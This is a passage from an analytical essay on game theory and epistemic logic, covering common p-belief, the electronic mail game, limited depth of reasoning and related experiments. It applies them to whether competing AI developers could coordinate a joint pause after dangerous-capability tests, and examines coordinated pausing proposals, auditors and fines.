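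Real evaluations may not meet these conditions. The fact does not stay fixed if a developer updates the model between tests, and successive tests are not independent if they share a blind spot. Suppose each of two developers has a 10 percent chance, independent of the other's, of using a set of tests that cannot detect the danger. Then neither can be more than 90 percent confident that the other has found the danger, however many tests they run. In 2013 Cripps and colleagues showed that common learning can fail without independence over time, and they found more general conditions under which it succeeds. Their 2008 paper showed that it can fail when signals have infinitely many possible values and are correlated between people.

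Communication can also prevent common learning. In 2011 Jakub Steiner and Colin Stewart studied people who receive conclusive news at random times and can tell each other about it. Awaya and Krishna report that Steiner and Stewart found this effect under certain conditions. The electronic mail game suggests how it might happen. If two developers don't exchange messages, each can grow steadily more confident that the other has found the danger by now. But if they normally do, a missing reply gives a developer reason to think that the other is a step behind in what it knows.

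### Correlated tests

Developers often have reason to use the same benchmarks or methods, which would make their tests likely to miss the same things. Awaya and Krishna show that this overlap can make it harder for developers to coordinate when they would lose a lot by pausing, even though each could better predict what the other found.

In their correlated version of the running example, each test still misses the danger with probability 1/5, but the two developers' tests in each round tend to give the same result. For a dangerous model, one round of testing has these probabilities:

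| Result of one round | Independent tests | Correlated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the danger | 16/25 | 18/25 |
| Only the first developer finds it | 4/25 | 2/25 |
| Only the second developer finds it | 4/25 | 2/25 |
| Both miss it | 1/25 | 3/25 |

When the tests are correlated, a developer whose test is positive thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other developer missed the danger in that round. If its own test is negative but it knows the model is dangerous, it puts that chance at 60 percent. With independent tests, it puts the chance at 20 percent in both cases.

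A developer with one positive result and one negative knows that the model is dangerous. If the tests are correlated, the probability that the other developer missed the danger in both rounds is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the first developer is 94 percent confident that the other has at least one positive result. With independent tests, as before, its confidence is 96 percent. Confidence is lower with correlated tests because correlation halves the other developer's chance of missing the danger in the round where the first got a positive result, but triples it in the round where the first got a negative.

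If the cost is 0.95, a developer with one positive result will pause with independent tests but not with correlated ones. With correlated tests, a developer with two positive results is 99 percent sure that the other has at least one. But it can now count on the other to pause only if the other also has two, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is below 0.95, so it continues as well, and nobody ever pauses. The danger can therefore be common *p*-belief for *p* up to, but not above, the confidence of a developer with one positive result.

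The same calculation gives this highest level for other numbers of tests:

| Tests by each developer | Independent tests | Correlated tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.964 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.987 |

With one test each, correlation helps because a developer that has found the danger has no negative result. A developer with a single positive result has more negative results as the number of tests grows. Both columns approach 1, as common learning requires.

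Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii found in 2023 that correlation does not affect how fast common learning occurs once people have enough signals. This is compatible with the table, because at any fixed cost below 1, enough tests of either kind make the plan to pause on any positive result workable. The plan then fails only if all of some developer's tests miss the danger, which has probability (1/5)^*T* for each developer with either kind of test.

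Correlated tests have a small advantage when the cost is moderate. At a cost of 0.6, developers with two tests each can pause on any positive result, whether the tests are correlated or independent. If the model is dangerous, both developers pause 93.4 percent of the time with correlated tests and 92.2 percent with independent ones, and it is less common for only one to pause. However, both miss the danger 1.4 percent of the time with correlated tests, compared with 0.2 percent with independent ones.

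Very strong correlation can help even when the cost is high. If a developer that misses the danger in a given round is at least 80 percent sure that the other missed it too, giving each developer two correlated tests supports a joint pause at least as well as giving each two independent ones. With perfect correlation, both developers always see the same results, so the tests are effectively public. But Awaya and Krishna prove that any imperfect correlation becomes a disadvantage once the number of tests is large enough.

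Their result is weaker for tests that can raise false alarms. One example has three possible results, two rounds of testing and a 50 percent prior chance of danger. In it, the second most pessimistic kind of developer has a confidence of about 0.954 with independent tests and 0.936 with correlated ones. For *p* between these values, the prior probability that the danger will be common *p*-belief is about 47 percent with independent tests and 4 percent with correlated ones. Common belief is still possible with correlated tests because developers that both get the most alarming result can rely on each other.

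### Delta-epsilon common knowledge

Private evidence may come as a score that can take any value in a range. The earlier approximate agreement theorems applied only when the possible states could be listed. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, removed this restriction with a new definition. A fact *A* is (*δ*, *ε*)-common knowledge on an event *B* if two conditions hold:

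- Each party can recognise some event *G* of its own that nearly coincides with *B*, in the sense that P(exactly one of *B* and *G* occurs) ≤ *δ* × P(*B*).
- The event *B* nearly guarantees the fact, in the sense that P(*B* occurs without *A*) ≤ *ε* × P(*B*).

When both numbers are zero, this is ordinary common knowledge. In the running example with independent tests, let *B* be the event that the model is dangerous and both developers have a positive result. Each developer can recognise its own positive result. If the model is dangerous, *B* has a probability of 0.9216, and the probability that a given developer alone has a positive result is 0.0384. Dividing the second by the first gives *δ* = 1/24, or about 0.042. The model is dangerous whenever *B* occurs, so *ε* is zero.

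The matching agreement theorem says that if two parties' estimates are (*δ*, *ε*)-common knowledge, they differ by at most

(2*δ* + *ε*) / (1 + *δ*)

provided that 3*δ* + 2*ε* is no more than 1. This is looser than Neeman's bound where both apply. Common 0.95-belief translates into a *δ* and *ε* of 1/19 each, for which the formula gives a maximum gap of 15 percentage points instead of 5.

The theorem also applies when people know each other's estimates only as ranges. If it is common knowledge that one developer's estimate is between 10 and 30 percent and the other's is between 50 and 70 percent, they cannot share a prior, because a shared prior would require the ranges to overlap.

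Joint action can be impossible even when *δ* and *ε* are small. In Morris's example of overlapping private readings, the model is safe only in state 0. Let *B* be the event that the model is dangerous. The first developer can always recognise *B*. The second can recognise the event that the state is 2 or higher, which differs from *B* only in state 1, or about 1 percent of *B*. The danger is therefore (0.01, 0)-common knowledge, but at a cost of 0.6 neither developer ever pauses. The definition averages the second developer's doubt over the whole event, but each developer must decide from its own reading. In state 1, the second developer's doubt is large enough to start a chain of refusals.

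Pawlowitsch and colleagues also apply their approach to conversations in which people mishear each other. Two people repeatedly exchange their current estimates of some quantity, and each announcement arrives with a random error whose variance is at most *ε*. In the long run, the average squared difference between their estimates is at most

2 × √(*ε* × the prior variance of the quantity)

For a danger with a prior probability of 1/2, the prior variance is 1/4. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, *ε* is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.01, so the estimates typically end up within about 10 points of each other. This is a worst case. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, the two parties could remove them by averaging over many announcements, but averaging would not remove a persistent misunderstanding of what the other party means by "dangerous".

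### Conclusions, test results or proof of receipt

Developers that can meet should exchange their test results in full. In the running example, both would then pause whenever any of the four tests was positive. At any cost below 1, they would pause for 99.8 percent of dangerous models if the tests are independent and 98.6 percent if they are correlated. Exchanging only conclusions would work as well in this simple case, but only because each developer knows which tests the other ran and how reliable they are. When evaluations overlap or differ in size, the developers also need to know which evaluations each ran and how many times.

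Test results are easier to verify than conclusions. The agreement theorem assumes honesty, but a developer that would gain from a rival's pause may exaggerate the risk. If it has to supply the prompts and outputs behind its claim, the rival can repeat the tests.

Reporting more results over an unreliable channel can make one developer less confident that another will pause. Suppose that two developers each run two independent tests and send one report, which fails to arrive with probability 0.1, and that neither confirms receipt. Each plans to pause if it has a positive result or hears of one. If they report all their results, a developer that has found the danger may learn that the other's tests were both negative. The other will then pause only if it receives the first developer's report, so the first is only 90 percent confident that the other will pause.

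If they report only positive results, a developer that has found the danger and hears nothing can't tell whether the other missed it or its report was lost. Its confidence that the other will pause is

(0.96 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.9) / (0.96 × 0.1 + 0.04) ≈ 0.97

This is higher than the 0.96 they could manage without communication. With correlated tests, the lowest confidence among developers that have found the danger rises from 0.94 to just over 0.96, so a joint pause becomes possible at a cost of 0.95. In this case, a single alarm sent only when a developer finds a danger is better than a full report.

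Evidence that the other developer has received a message can help further. In *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2018) give each player a private reading of how many messages the other has received. The reading is usually correct and otherwise one too high. If it is accurate enough, the players can act jointly even when there is no limit on the number of confirmations.

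With the running payoffs, suppose that 10 percent of messages fail and 10 percent of readings are wrong. The first developer can pause once it has received a certain number of messages, and the second can pause once its reading shows that the first has received that many. The first is then certain that the second will pause, and the second is at least 80 percent sure that the first will, which is more than the 60 percent it needs. A log showing each company which safety reports the other's executives have opened could provide such readings. But it is still an equilibrium for both developers to continue whatever they observe, so they would have to settle on the pausing rule beforehand.

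## 2011 to 2026: what reasoning errors do to common belief

The calculations so far assume that each developer draws the right conclusion from its evidence and correctly predicts how the other will reason. Real companies don't reliably do either. A team can dismiss a genuine warning as a glitch, an executive can stop after one or two steps of reasoning about what a rival thinks, and a company can overestimate how careless its rival is. These errors affect a joint pause differently, and some make it easier.

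### Failing to act on the evidence

In the running example, two tests each support a joint pause at any cost up to 0.96. Suppose now that a developer with a positive result has a 2 percent chance of failing to act on it, independently of the other developer, and that both know this. A developer that has found the danger and understood it can count on the other only if the other has also found it and responds correctly:

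P(the other finds the danger and acts on it) = 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.9408

At a cost of 0.95, neither developer now pauses, although each would have acted correctly 98 percent of the time. At a cost of 0.6, the plan still works. The errors then have only a direct effect, lowering the share of dangerous models for which both developers pause from 92.2 percent to about 88.5 percent.

A joint pause can tolerate more error when the evidence is a conclusive public report. If an auditor publishes proof of the danger, each developer doubts only whether the other will act on it, so its confidence is 0.98 and a joint pause at a cost of 0.95 remains possible. More private tests also raise confidence, to about 0.972 with three tests per developer, but no number of them can raise it above 0.98.

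The same small error rate matters more in a larger group. If a pause needs everyone and costs 0.6, errors lower the limit on group size from 13 developers to nine when each has two private tests. With a conclusive public report, the limit is 26. These figures assume that developers err independently. If a badly worded report would mislead either both developers or neither, one that reads it correctly can be sure that the other has too, but sometimes both will misread it and carry on.

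If nobody suspects the errors, the developers keep to the plan. At a cost of 0.95, a developer with a positive result still puts the chance of a successful pause at 0.96, so it pauses and expects to gain 0.01. The true chance is 0.9408, so it loses about 0.009 on average. By their own payoffs, the developers would do better to continue. But they pause together for 88.5 percent of dangerous models, compared with none if they knew about the errors, and people outside the two companies might well prefer that. Accurately reporting how often warnings get lost inside companies could therefore end a joint pause that had been working.

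### Reasoning only a few steps

In the electronic mail game, coordination fails because each player reasons through every possible number of messages. Economists model people who stop earlier by sorting them into levels. A level-0 player follows a simple habit. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and each higher-level player chooses the best reply to players it believes are at lower levels than its own. In *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, Strzalecki (2014) used such models to show when the argument against coordination stops.

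His analysis also applies to the two developers that confirm a safety report back and forth, with a cost of 0.6 and a 10 percent chance that each message fails. Suppose level-0 developers always pause. A level-1 first developer expects the other to pause, so it pauses whenever it has found the danger. A level-1 second developer pauses if it has received the report. Otherwise it continues, because it thinks the model is probably safe.

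A level-2 first developer that has received no confirmation faces a harder choice. If it is sure that the second developer is at level 1, it expects a pause only if its report arrived, which has a probability of 47 percent. That is below 60 percent, so it waits for a confirmation. If every developer believes that the other is exactly one level below it, this caution spreads upwards, and each developer pauses only once its own system has sent a minimum number of messages:

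| Level | Minimum for the first developer | Minimum for the second developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |

Each developer will pause after enough messages, but developers at higher levels need more, so no single number is enough for everyone. Perfect reasoners are the limiting case, and no number of messages is enough for them.

The result changes if developers think that others may be much less sophisticated than they are. Suppose a first developer without a confirmation thinks there is a 24 percent chance that the second is at level 0 and will pause regardless. Its confidence in a joint pause is then 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.47, or about 0.60, which is just enough. If first developers at every level think this, they all pause as soon as they find the danger, and second developers that receive the report can rely on them to pause.

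Strzalecki proved a more general version. With the payoffs in the running example, his condition is roughly that, as developers become more sophisticated, the probability they give to others being nearly as sophisticated does not stay above 76 percent. If this holds, the same number of messages is enough for developers at every level to pause. A widely used model in which everyone's beliefs come from one fixed mix of levels meets this condition. The result also holds if some developers reason without limit and know how common such developers are. At a threshold of 60 percent, these developers can make up nearly 40 percent of the population.

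The result depends on what level-0 players do. If they never pause, nobody else does either. If they pause at random, they must do so more than 60 percent of the time for the result to hold. It also holds if they pause only after a certain number of messages, however large that number is.

Strzalecki cites an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer in which people played a version of the electronic mail game repeatedly with changing partners. In the early rounds, more people attacked as the number of messages rose, and nobody held back after six or more. In later rounds, people required more and more messages before attacking, until they required more than the experiment allowed. The players may have learned that others were more cautious than they had thought, or had time to think the game through. Either way, a pausing rule that relies on confirmations might work the first time companies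 use it and fail once they have practised it. The cap on messages makes the game formally different from Rubinstein's, and Strzalecki notes that people behaved differently in experiments on similar games.

Limited reasoning also changes the outcome when developers have private estimates of severity. At a cost of 0.6, perfect reasoners pause together only at severities above 1.2, however accurate their estimates are. Suppose that no estimate is off by more than 0.01, that a level-0 developer always pauses, and that a developer at any higher level expects the other to be one level below. A level-1 developer then pauses at any estimate above 0.6. Two estimates can differ by at most 0.02, so a level-2 developer with an estimate above 0.62 is sure that a level-1 developer will pause, and pauses too. By the same reasoning, a level-3 developer pauses above 0.64, and the cutoff cannot reach 1.2 before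 level 31. Developers that think only a few steps ahead therefore avoid most of the loss, and more accurate estimates help them. *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning* (2016) analyzes how limited reasoning affects coordination.

### Misjudging how the other party reasons

A joint pause can also fail when neither developer misjudges the danger. Suppose both always act correctly on a positive result, but the first wrongly believes that the second fails to do so 2 percent of the time. At a cost of 0.95, the first continues because it gives a joint pause a probability of only 0.9408, which is below the cost.

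The false belief can also lie further down the chain. Suppose each developer knows the other is reliable, but the first thinks the second suspects it of failing 2 percent of the time. The first then expects the second to continue, so it continues as well. The result is the same however many layers down the false belief lies, as long as the developers reason that far. A developer that stops reasoning sooner will pause as if the suspicion did not exist.

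A plan can withstand less suspicion the closer the cost is to the limit. At a cost of 0.95, it can withstand a suspected failure rate of up to about 1 percent with private tests and 5 percent with a conclusive public report. At a cost of 0.6, the figures are 37.5 and 40 percent, so small misjudgements do no harm.

In Strzalecki's model, players' beliefs about others also matter more than their own ability to reason. A player who becomes able to reason further behaves as before if those beliefs stay the same, while a change in beliefs can alter behavior even when ability doesn't change. Training staff to think more carefully about rivals could therefore have little effect on a joint pause unless it also changed their beliefs about the rivals' staff.

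### The canteen experiment

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, used a game about two colleagues to test how people handle chains of this kind. The colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only her own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they do best to meet in the canteen for coffee. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. Each chooses without consulting the other and states how certain she is that they have made the same choice.

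Arriving earlier gives a player more levels of knowledge. Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that she has time for coffee but not that her colleague does. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows that both have time, because her colleague must have arrived at 8:30 or 8:50. If she arrives at 8:30, she also knows that her colleague knows that both have time. Each additional ten minutes earlier adds a level, but no arrival time is early enough for common knowledge.

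The experiment had 802 participants. The main group, 680 people recruited online, each started with a $10 bonus and lost part of it in each of up to ten rounds. Players who said they were very certain lost 1 cent if both players went to the canteen before 9:00 and 2 cents if both went to their offices. They lost $9.21 if the two went to different places or if either chose the canteen at 9:00 or later. Players who gave the lowest level of certainty lost only $1.39 in these cases. The other 122 participants, all students, played up to 30 rounds with a notional $30 and no cash payment.

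The players can be sure of going to the same place only if both always choose the office. If one player would go to the canteen at 8:30, her colleague must go there at 8:40 to be sure of matching her. She must then also go at 8:50, and her colleague must go at 9:00, which is too late. Two players who always chose the office and said they were very certain would each have kept $9.80.

Hardly anyone played this way. Participants chose the canteen about 90 percent of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. When both arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 80 percent of the time, but when one of them arrived at 8:50, almost half the pairs ended up in different places. The online players kept $2.36 of their bonus on average, and more than half of them lost all of it. Eighteen percent of one student group and 31 percent of the other lost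 everything. Failures made players somewhat less certain but did not lead them to a better strategy.

The researchers also asked participants what time would be safe to go to the canteen if they could agree on one beforehand. About three-quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4 percent chose the answer that no time was safe. When asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89 percent said it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. Bolander and colleagues conclude that people mistake a few levels of knowledge for common knowledge, but accept that some participants may have understood the term in its everyday sense.

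The players' choices are weaker evidence of a mistake than their losses suggest. A player loses as much by going to the office alone as by going to the canteen alone, so if she is very certain, she does best to go wherever her colleague is more likely to go. Since most people who arrived at 8:40 or earlier chose the canteen, someone who arrived at 8:30 was right to choose it too. If only one player had always chosen the office, she would have missed her colleague very often.

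The answers about a safe time can also be read another way. Suppose the colleagues agree to go to the canteen whenever they arrive before 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 is then certain to meet her colleague there, so 8:40 is a defensible answer. Only pairs who arrive at 8:50 and 9:00, or one pair in six, would miss each other. The agreement would still be bad with these penalties, because those failures would cost far more than the coffee is worth.

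Overconfidence at the boundary was a clearer mistake. Players who arrived at 8:50 typically said they were at least "somewhat certain", which the scoring treated as 75 percent, although almost half of their pairs failed to match. At that level of certainty, a failure cost $2.77, twice the minimum penalty.

The results do not show how often companies would pause, because the penalties differ. A developer that continues alone in the running example loses nothing, whereas a colleague who goes to her office alone in the experiment receives the full penalty. But the experiment suggests that if companies agreed to pause whenever a danger score exceeded some level, most failures would occur close to that level, where the companies would not be cautious enough.

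### Private messages and public announcements

Other experiments have compared several levels of knowledge with a public announcement. In a 2014 experiment by Kyle Thomas and colleagues, participants imagined being a baker or a butcher. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit of 1 or try to make hot dogs with the other. When the price of hot dogs was high, each earned 1.1 if both tried, but a merchant who tried alone earned nothing. Trying was therefore worthwhile only if a participant was at least about 91 percent sure that the other would try too.

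All participants learned that the price was high, but they learned it in four different ways:

- **Private message.** A messenger told the participant the price but could say nothing about what the other merchant knew.
- **One more level.** The participant also learned that the other merchant knew the price, but that the other did not know that the participant knew it.
- **Two more levels.** The other merchant would learn the price and learn that the participant knew it, but would not learn that the participant expected this.
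- **Public announcement.** A loudspeaker broadcast the price to both.

Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016) analysed the results in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*. Participants tried to work together least often after a private message and most often after the announcement. They tried at similar rates in the two conditions in between, even though one gave them an extra level of knowledge. Bolander and colleagues cite further experiments, on topics such as charity and helping strangers, in which people also chose differently after public announcements.

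Krafft and colleagues compared four models of these choices. In the model that fit best, people estimate the highest *p* for which there is common *p*-belief that the price is high, and then take part with probability *p*. Common *p*-belief is only as strong as the weakest level in the chain. In the two middle conditions, someone is equally unsure at some level, so the model predicts similar behaviour in both. A model in which people reason a fixed number of steps and then choose the best action made predictions that were too extreme.

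This is suggestive evidence at most. The models had to match only four conditions, and the researchers chose some assumptions because they improved the fit. A model in which people reason a few steps but choose in proportion to their confidence fit nearly as well, although it did not reproduce the similarity between the middle conditions.

If developers behaved like the participants in the best-fitting model, a developer in the running example would pause after 96 percent of positive results, whatever the cost. A rival that chose strictly by expected payoff would then be only about 92 percent confident of a joint pause (0.96 × 0.96). It would pause at a cost of 0.6 but not at 0.95. After a conclusive public report, the first developer would always pause, and the rival could rely on that.

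The original experiments found that participants' choices did not vary with the payoffs. If the same were true of companies, compensating them for failed pauses would achieve less than the theory predicts, and public announcements would be the better tool. But companies with billions of dollars at stake have more reason to calculate their payoffs than the participants did.

### The case against common knowledge

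People evidently respond to public announcements, but philosophers disagree about whether common knowledge explains this. Harvey Lederman argues in his thesis, *Uncommon Knowledge*, that it does not. He grants that models with common knowledge are useful simplifications but denies that they describe what people have in mind when they act together.

In one of his examples, the two generals exchange no messages, but an angel privately and truthfully tells each one that the other will attack. Each then has good reason to attack, although neither knows what the angel told the other. So they can rationally act together without common knowledge that they will. But common knowledge that the first message arrived would not be enough. If a general doubted that the message's arrival would make the other attack, he would still doubt it after angels publicly announced the arrival to both of them.

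This seems to conflict with proofs that generals who attack together must have common knowledge that they are attacking. Lederman argues that the models used in these proofs assume what they appear to prove. In them, it is automatically common belief that each general attacks only if he believes that the other will. Suppose instead that the generals believe this about each other for only the first thousand levels. Then an imagined general further down the chain can attack without believing that the other will, and the two real generals can attack without common belief that they will. The imagined general plays the same role as Strzalecki's level-0 player, who stops the argument against coordination by acting without good reason.

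Lederman proposes that people act on their first strong impression of what others will do. Generals who have exchanged 17 messages attack because each thinks that 17 is plainly enough for the other. He considers this rational, because generals who tried to follow the reasoning to its end might never attack. He also suggests that some puzzles in this field create their own difficulty by persuading people that beliefs about beliefs matter, which makes them doubt what others will do. Camerer's experiment fits this account poorly, since the number of messages that seemed plainly enough kept rising as people gained experience.

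### The sailboat case

Lederman's main example is a game show in which two ideal reasoners can clearly see each other and the stage. The hosts bring out a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with another boat chosen at random. If the new mast is taller and both players press a button, each wins $1,000. A player loses $100 for pressing alone or when the new mast is not taller. The new mast is 300 cm tall.

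It seems obvious that both players can see that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and that this is public between them. But nobody judges height exactly. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to one player, for all she knows it looks 299 cm tall to the other. If it did, for all he knew it would look 298 cm tall to her. After 200 such steps, the chain reaches 100 cm. So the players do not have common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and Lederman concludes that public information need not be common knowledge, even among ideal reasoners. Graded evidence about an AI model has the same structure, so every company could see that a danger was far above the level that warranted a pause without this being common knowledge among them.

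Sbardolini (2024) argues in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* that settling for common belief with a high enough probability does not solve the problem, because one can build the same chain with probabilities. The paper attributes a version of the proposal to the philosopher Cédric Paternotte, among others. They hold that communication can make common belief at least somewhat probable, and that for many practical purposes this is as good as common knowledge.

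Whether that is a problem depends on the action threshold. A player who presses risks $100 to win $1,000, so she needs to be only about 9 percent confident that the other will press. Suppose both plan to press whenever the mast looks taller than 110 cm, and each is equally likely to slightly overestimate or underestimate its height. If the mast looks barely taller than 110 cm to one player, she thinks the other has about a 50 percent chance of pressing. That is far more than she needs, so the plan works, and at 300 cm neither has any real doubt that the other will press.

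If a player who pressed wrongly lost $1,500 instead, the threshold would be 60 percent. Refusals would then spread upwards from the edge, as they do with private estimates of severity, but they would not stop, because a taller mast does not bring a bigger prize. If the boats came in every height, perfect reasoners would never press, however tall the mast looked. Developers whose threshold is below one half can therefore ignore the sailboat chain. Those with a higher threshold need a public report, a test with a clear gap between safe and dangerous results, or rivals who don't think too many steps ahead.

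### Common knowledge as an ideal

Sbardolini accepts that ordinary people do not have common knowledge but defends theories that use it. He says they describe ideally rational people, who are never unsure how things appear to each other and never disagree. Such people can have common knowledge, and studying them shows how coordination through reasoning is possible. The theories do not predict how ordinary people behave. Ordinary people rely on a few levels of knowledge and sometimes guess wrong, as when two pedestrians trying to pass each other keep stepping to the same side.

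Other philosophers have compared common knowledge to a frictionless plane, a simplification that real cases approach as friction decreases. Sbardolini rejects this comparison because of the electronic mail game, in which perfect reasoners behave the same way after a million messages as after one, and change their behaviour only if the number of messages is infinite. He instead compares common knowledge to the assumption that boiling water contains infinitely many molecules. This false assumption helps physicists explain the sudden change from liquid to vapour without specifying how many molecules the change requires.

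This argument relies on measuring closeness to common knowledge by the number of levels. If closeness is measured by the parties' confidence in each other, as Monderer and Samet propose, the comparison with friction works again. Strzalecki also counts levels but limits how far people reason, which removes the jump too. Sbardolini acknowledges that the jump depends on unrealistic details. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson found in 2001 that players can coordinate after finitely many messages if sending them is voluntary or costly. Sbardolini also notes that experiments on the game have not settled how people play it.

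Developers cannot tell from an ideal how far they fall short of it. Two companies that disagree about what an evaluation means are not Sbardolini's ideal reasoners, and his account does not cover how they should act. They can at least use the probabilistic theory to work out how confident they need to be.

### The reply from publicity

In *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, Bozdag and Roy (2025) return to Lewis's account to defend the intuition that the sailboat's height is public. They credit Paternotte with suggesting that this account describes what it is for something to be public. On the game show, the players can clearly see the stage and each other. This shared situation is the basis, in Lewis's sense, for their reasons to believe.

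Their argument relies on the difference between having a reason to believe something and being able to rule out the alternative. A player has a strong reason to believe the mast is about 300 cm tall, but she cannot rule out that it is slightly shorter, or that it looks slightly shorter to the other player. Each step in Lederman's chain adds another possibility of this kind, but no step gives her a reason to believe that the mast looks that short to anyone. So she can have reasons to believe, at every level, that both players take the mast to be taller than 100 cm, even though she cannot rule out the alternative at every level. The height is then public in Lewis's sense without being common knowledge in the usual sense.

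The reply depends on two assumptions that are more likely to hold for sailboats than for AI models. One is Lewis's requirement that the parties share standards of reasoning, which two companies may not meet. An auditor could help by getting the companies to agree, before it runs a test, on what each possible result would mean, so that the result could serve as a basis for common knowledge.

The other assumption is that a reason to believe is enough to act on. Bozdag and Roy allow reasons to vary in strength and point to Paternotte's work for a version that uses probabilities. Two companies could have reasons, at every level, to believe that a model is dangerous, and still find those reasons too weak to justify a pause that lowers a company's payoff by 0.6.

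## 2023 to 2026: proposals for joint pauses and the incentives they assume

Developers could remove many of their doubts about each other by agreeing beforehand what a test result means and how they will all respond. The best-known early call for a joint pause, an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in March 2023, came without any such agreement. It asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that no company could be confident that the others would follow. The failure to pause is consistent with an assurance problem, but also with a social dilemma, in which each company prefers to continue whatever the others do.

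### The coordinated pausing scheme

Later in 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed tying pauses to test results. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
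3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the threshold for pausing.

Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure and which models count as similar. Both gaps could undermine a pause even after everyone has seen the failed test. Suppose one developer's model fails and a joint pause requires that developer and nine others to stop. If each of the other nine independently has a 0.95 probability of accepting that the finding covers its own model, the first developer puts the probability of a joint pause at 0.95^9, or about 0.63. That is just above the 0.6 needed to justify pausing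 in the running example. If each of the nine had a 0.94 probability of accepting, the probability of a joint pause would be 0.57 and the first developer would continue.

In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98 percent agreed that companies building advanced AI should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93 percent agreed that they should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. But a developer deciding whether to pause needs to know what its rivals will do, which may differ from what experts think those rivals should do.

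### What developers would know under each version

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ in who reports a failed test and who enforces the pause:

| Version | Who reports a failed test | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, in public | Nobody, though whistleblowers may speak up | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The developer, to the others | The other developers | The developers together |
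| Mutual auditor | An auditor they all use | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results before releasing a model, so everyone can see a failure and knows that the others can see it too. The failure could then be close to common knowledge, but each developer would still decide for itself whether it was serious and how long to pause. Rivals could not tell whether a developer that had not yet paused was still deciding or had chosen to continue. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to this one.

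A pausing agreement makes each developer's promise common knowledge before anyone finds a danger. It can also change the payoffs. Suppose a developer in the running example pays a fine *f* if it continues after learning of a failed test. If it is sure of the danger, it pauses when the probability that the other will pause is at least *c* − *f*. With a cost *c* of 0.6, a fine of 0.25 lowers the threshold to 0.35.

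A fine can also turn a social dilemma back into an assurance problem. If a developer gains 0.5 from continuing while the other pauses, a pause that costs 0.6 is not worthwhile even if the developer is certain the other will pause. A fine of 0.25 makes the pause worthwhile at 70 percent confidence that the other will pause. If the fine is at least as large as the cost of pausing, each developer does best to pause regardless of what it expects the other to do, so the only common knowledge they need is of the contract.

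The fine deters developers only if they expect to have to pay it. If a breach has a 50% chance of going unnoticed, the fine has to be twice as large as it would be if detection were certain, and rivals watching each other from outside might miss many breaches. Alaga and Schuett add that a developer might break the contract and pay the fine, so they suggest penalties tied to revenue. They also doubt that developers would sign such a contract, and Felstead warns that a binding agreement between competitors to stop work risks breaking antitrust law.

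Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor particularly promising. Every developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which tests all their models and may tell each of them when any model fails. Each developer would know that the others had accepted the same tests and the same definition of failure. This would partly provide the shared standards of reasoning that Lewis required for common knowledge. Because the auditor would have access to the models, it could also check, at least to some extent, that developers had paused.

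Using several auditors would give developers more choice but require them to agree on thresholds across different tests. A developer that had fallen behind might also seek a failed test so that it could catch up while the others paused.

A law would give developers the strongest basis for expecting their rivals to pause, if it applied to all of them and they expected the regulator to enforce it. Alaga and Schuett think governments should eventually require pauses, but they warn that legislation is slow and that regulators may face pressure to be lenient with the industry.

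### Separate notices and a published finding

The developer with the failed model could email the others, announce the failure publicly or ask a third party to tell them. The choice matters more as the group grows. Suppose again that all ten developers must pause at a loss of 0.6, that each private notice has a 10 percent chance of not reaching anyone who can order a pause, and that nobody confirms receipt.

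If the developer that found the danger writes to the other nine, it is about 39 percent confident (0.9^9) that all of them received the notice. Each recipient knows that the sender is informed, which leaves eight others in doubt, but it is still only 43 percent confident, so nobody pauses. An auditor that sends ten private notices does no better, because each recipient is 39 percent confident that the other nine received theirs.

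Publishing a finding makes each developer more confident that the others have seen it. If each of ten developers has only a 1 percent chance of overlooking a published finding, a developer that has seen it can be 91 percent confident that the other nine have too. This confidence comes from publication rather than from having an auditor, so the auditor's contracts should let it announce a failure to everyone at once. It could publish the verdict and withhold any details that would help others reproduce the dangerous capability.

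Private notices would be good enough if the pause could succeed without every developer. If it needed only eight of ten, a developer that received an auditor's private notice would be about 95 percent confident that enough others had received theirs.

Developers still have to believe a published finding. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that after repeated alarms people might ignore justified ones. If developers thought that four in ten published alarms were false, their confidence in a successful pause would fall from 91 percent to about 55 percent, which is below the threshold.

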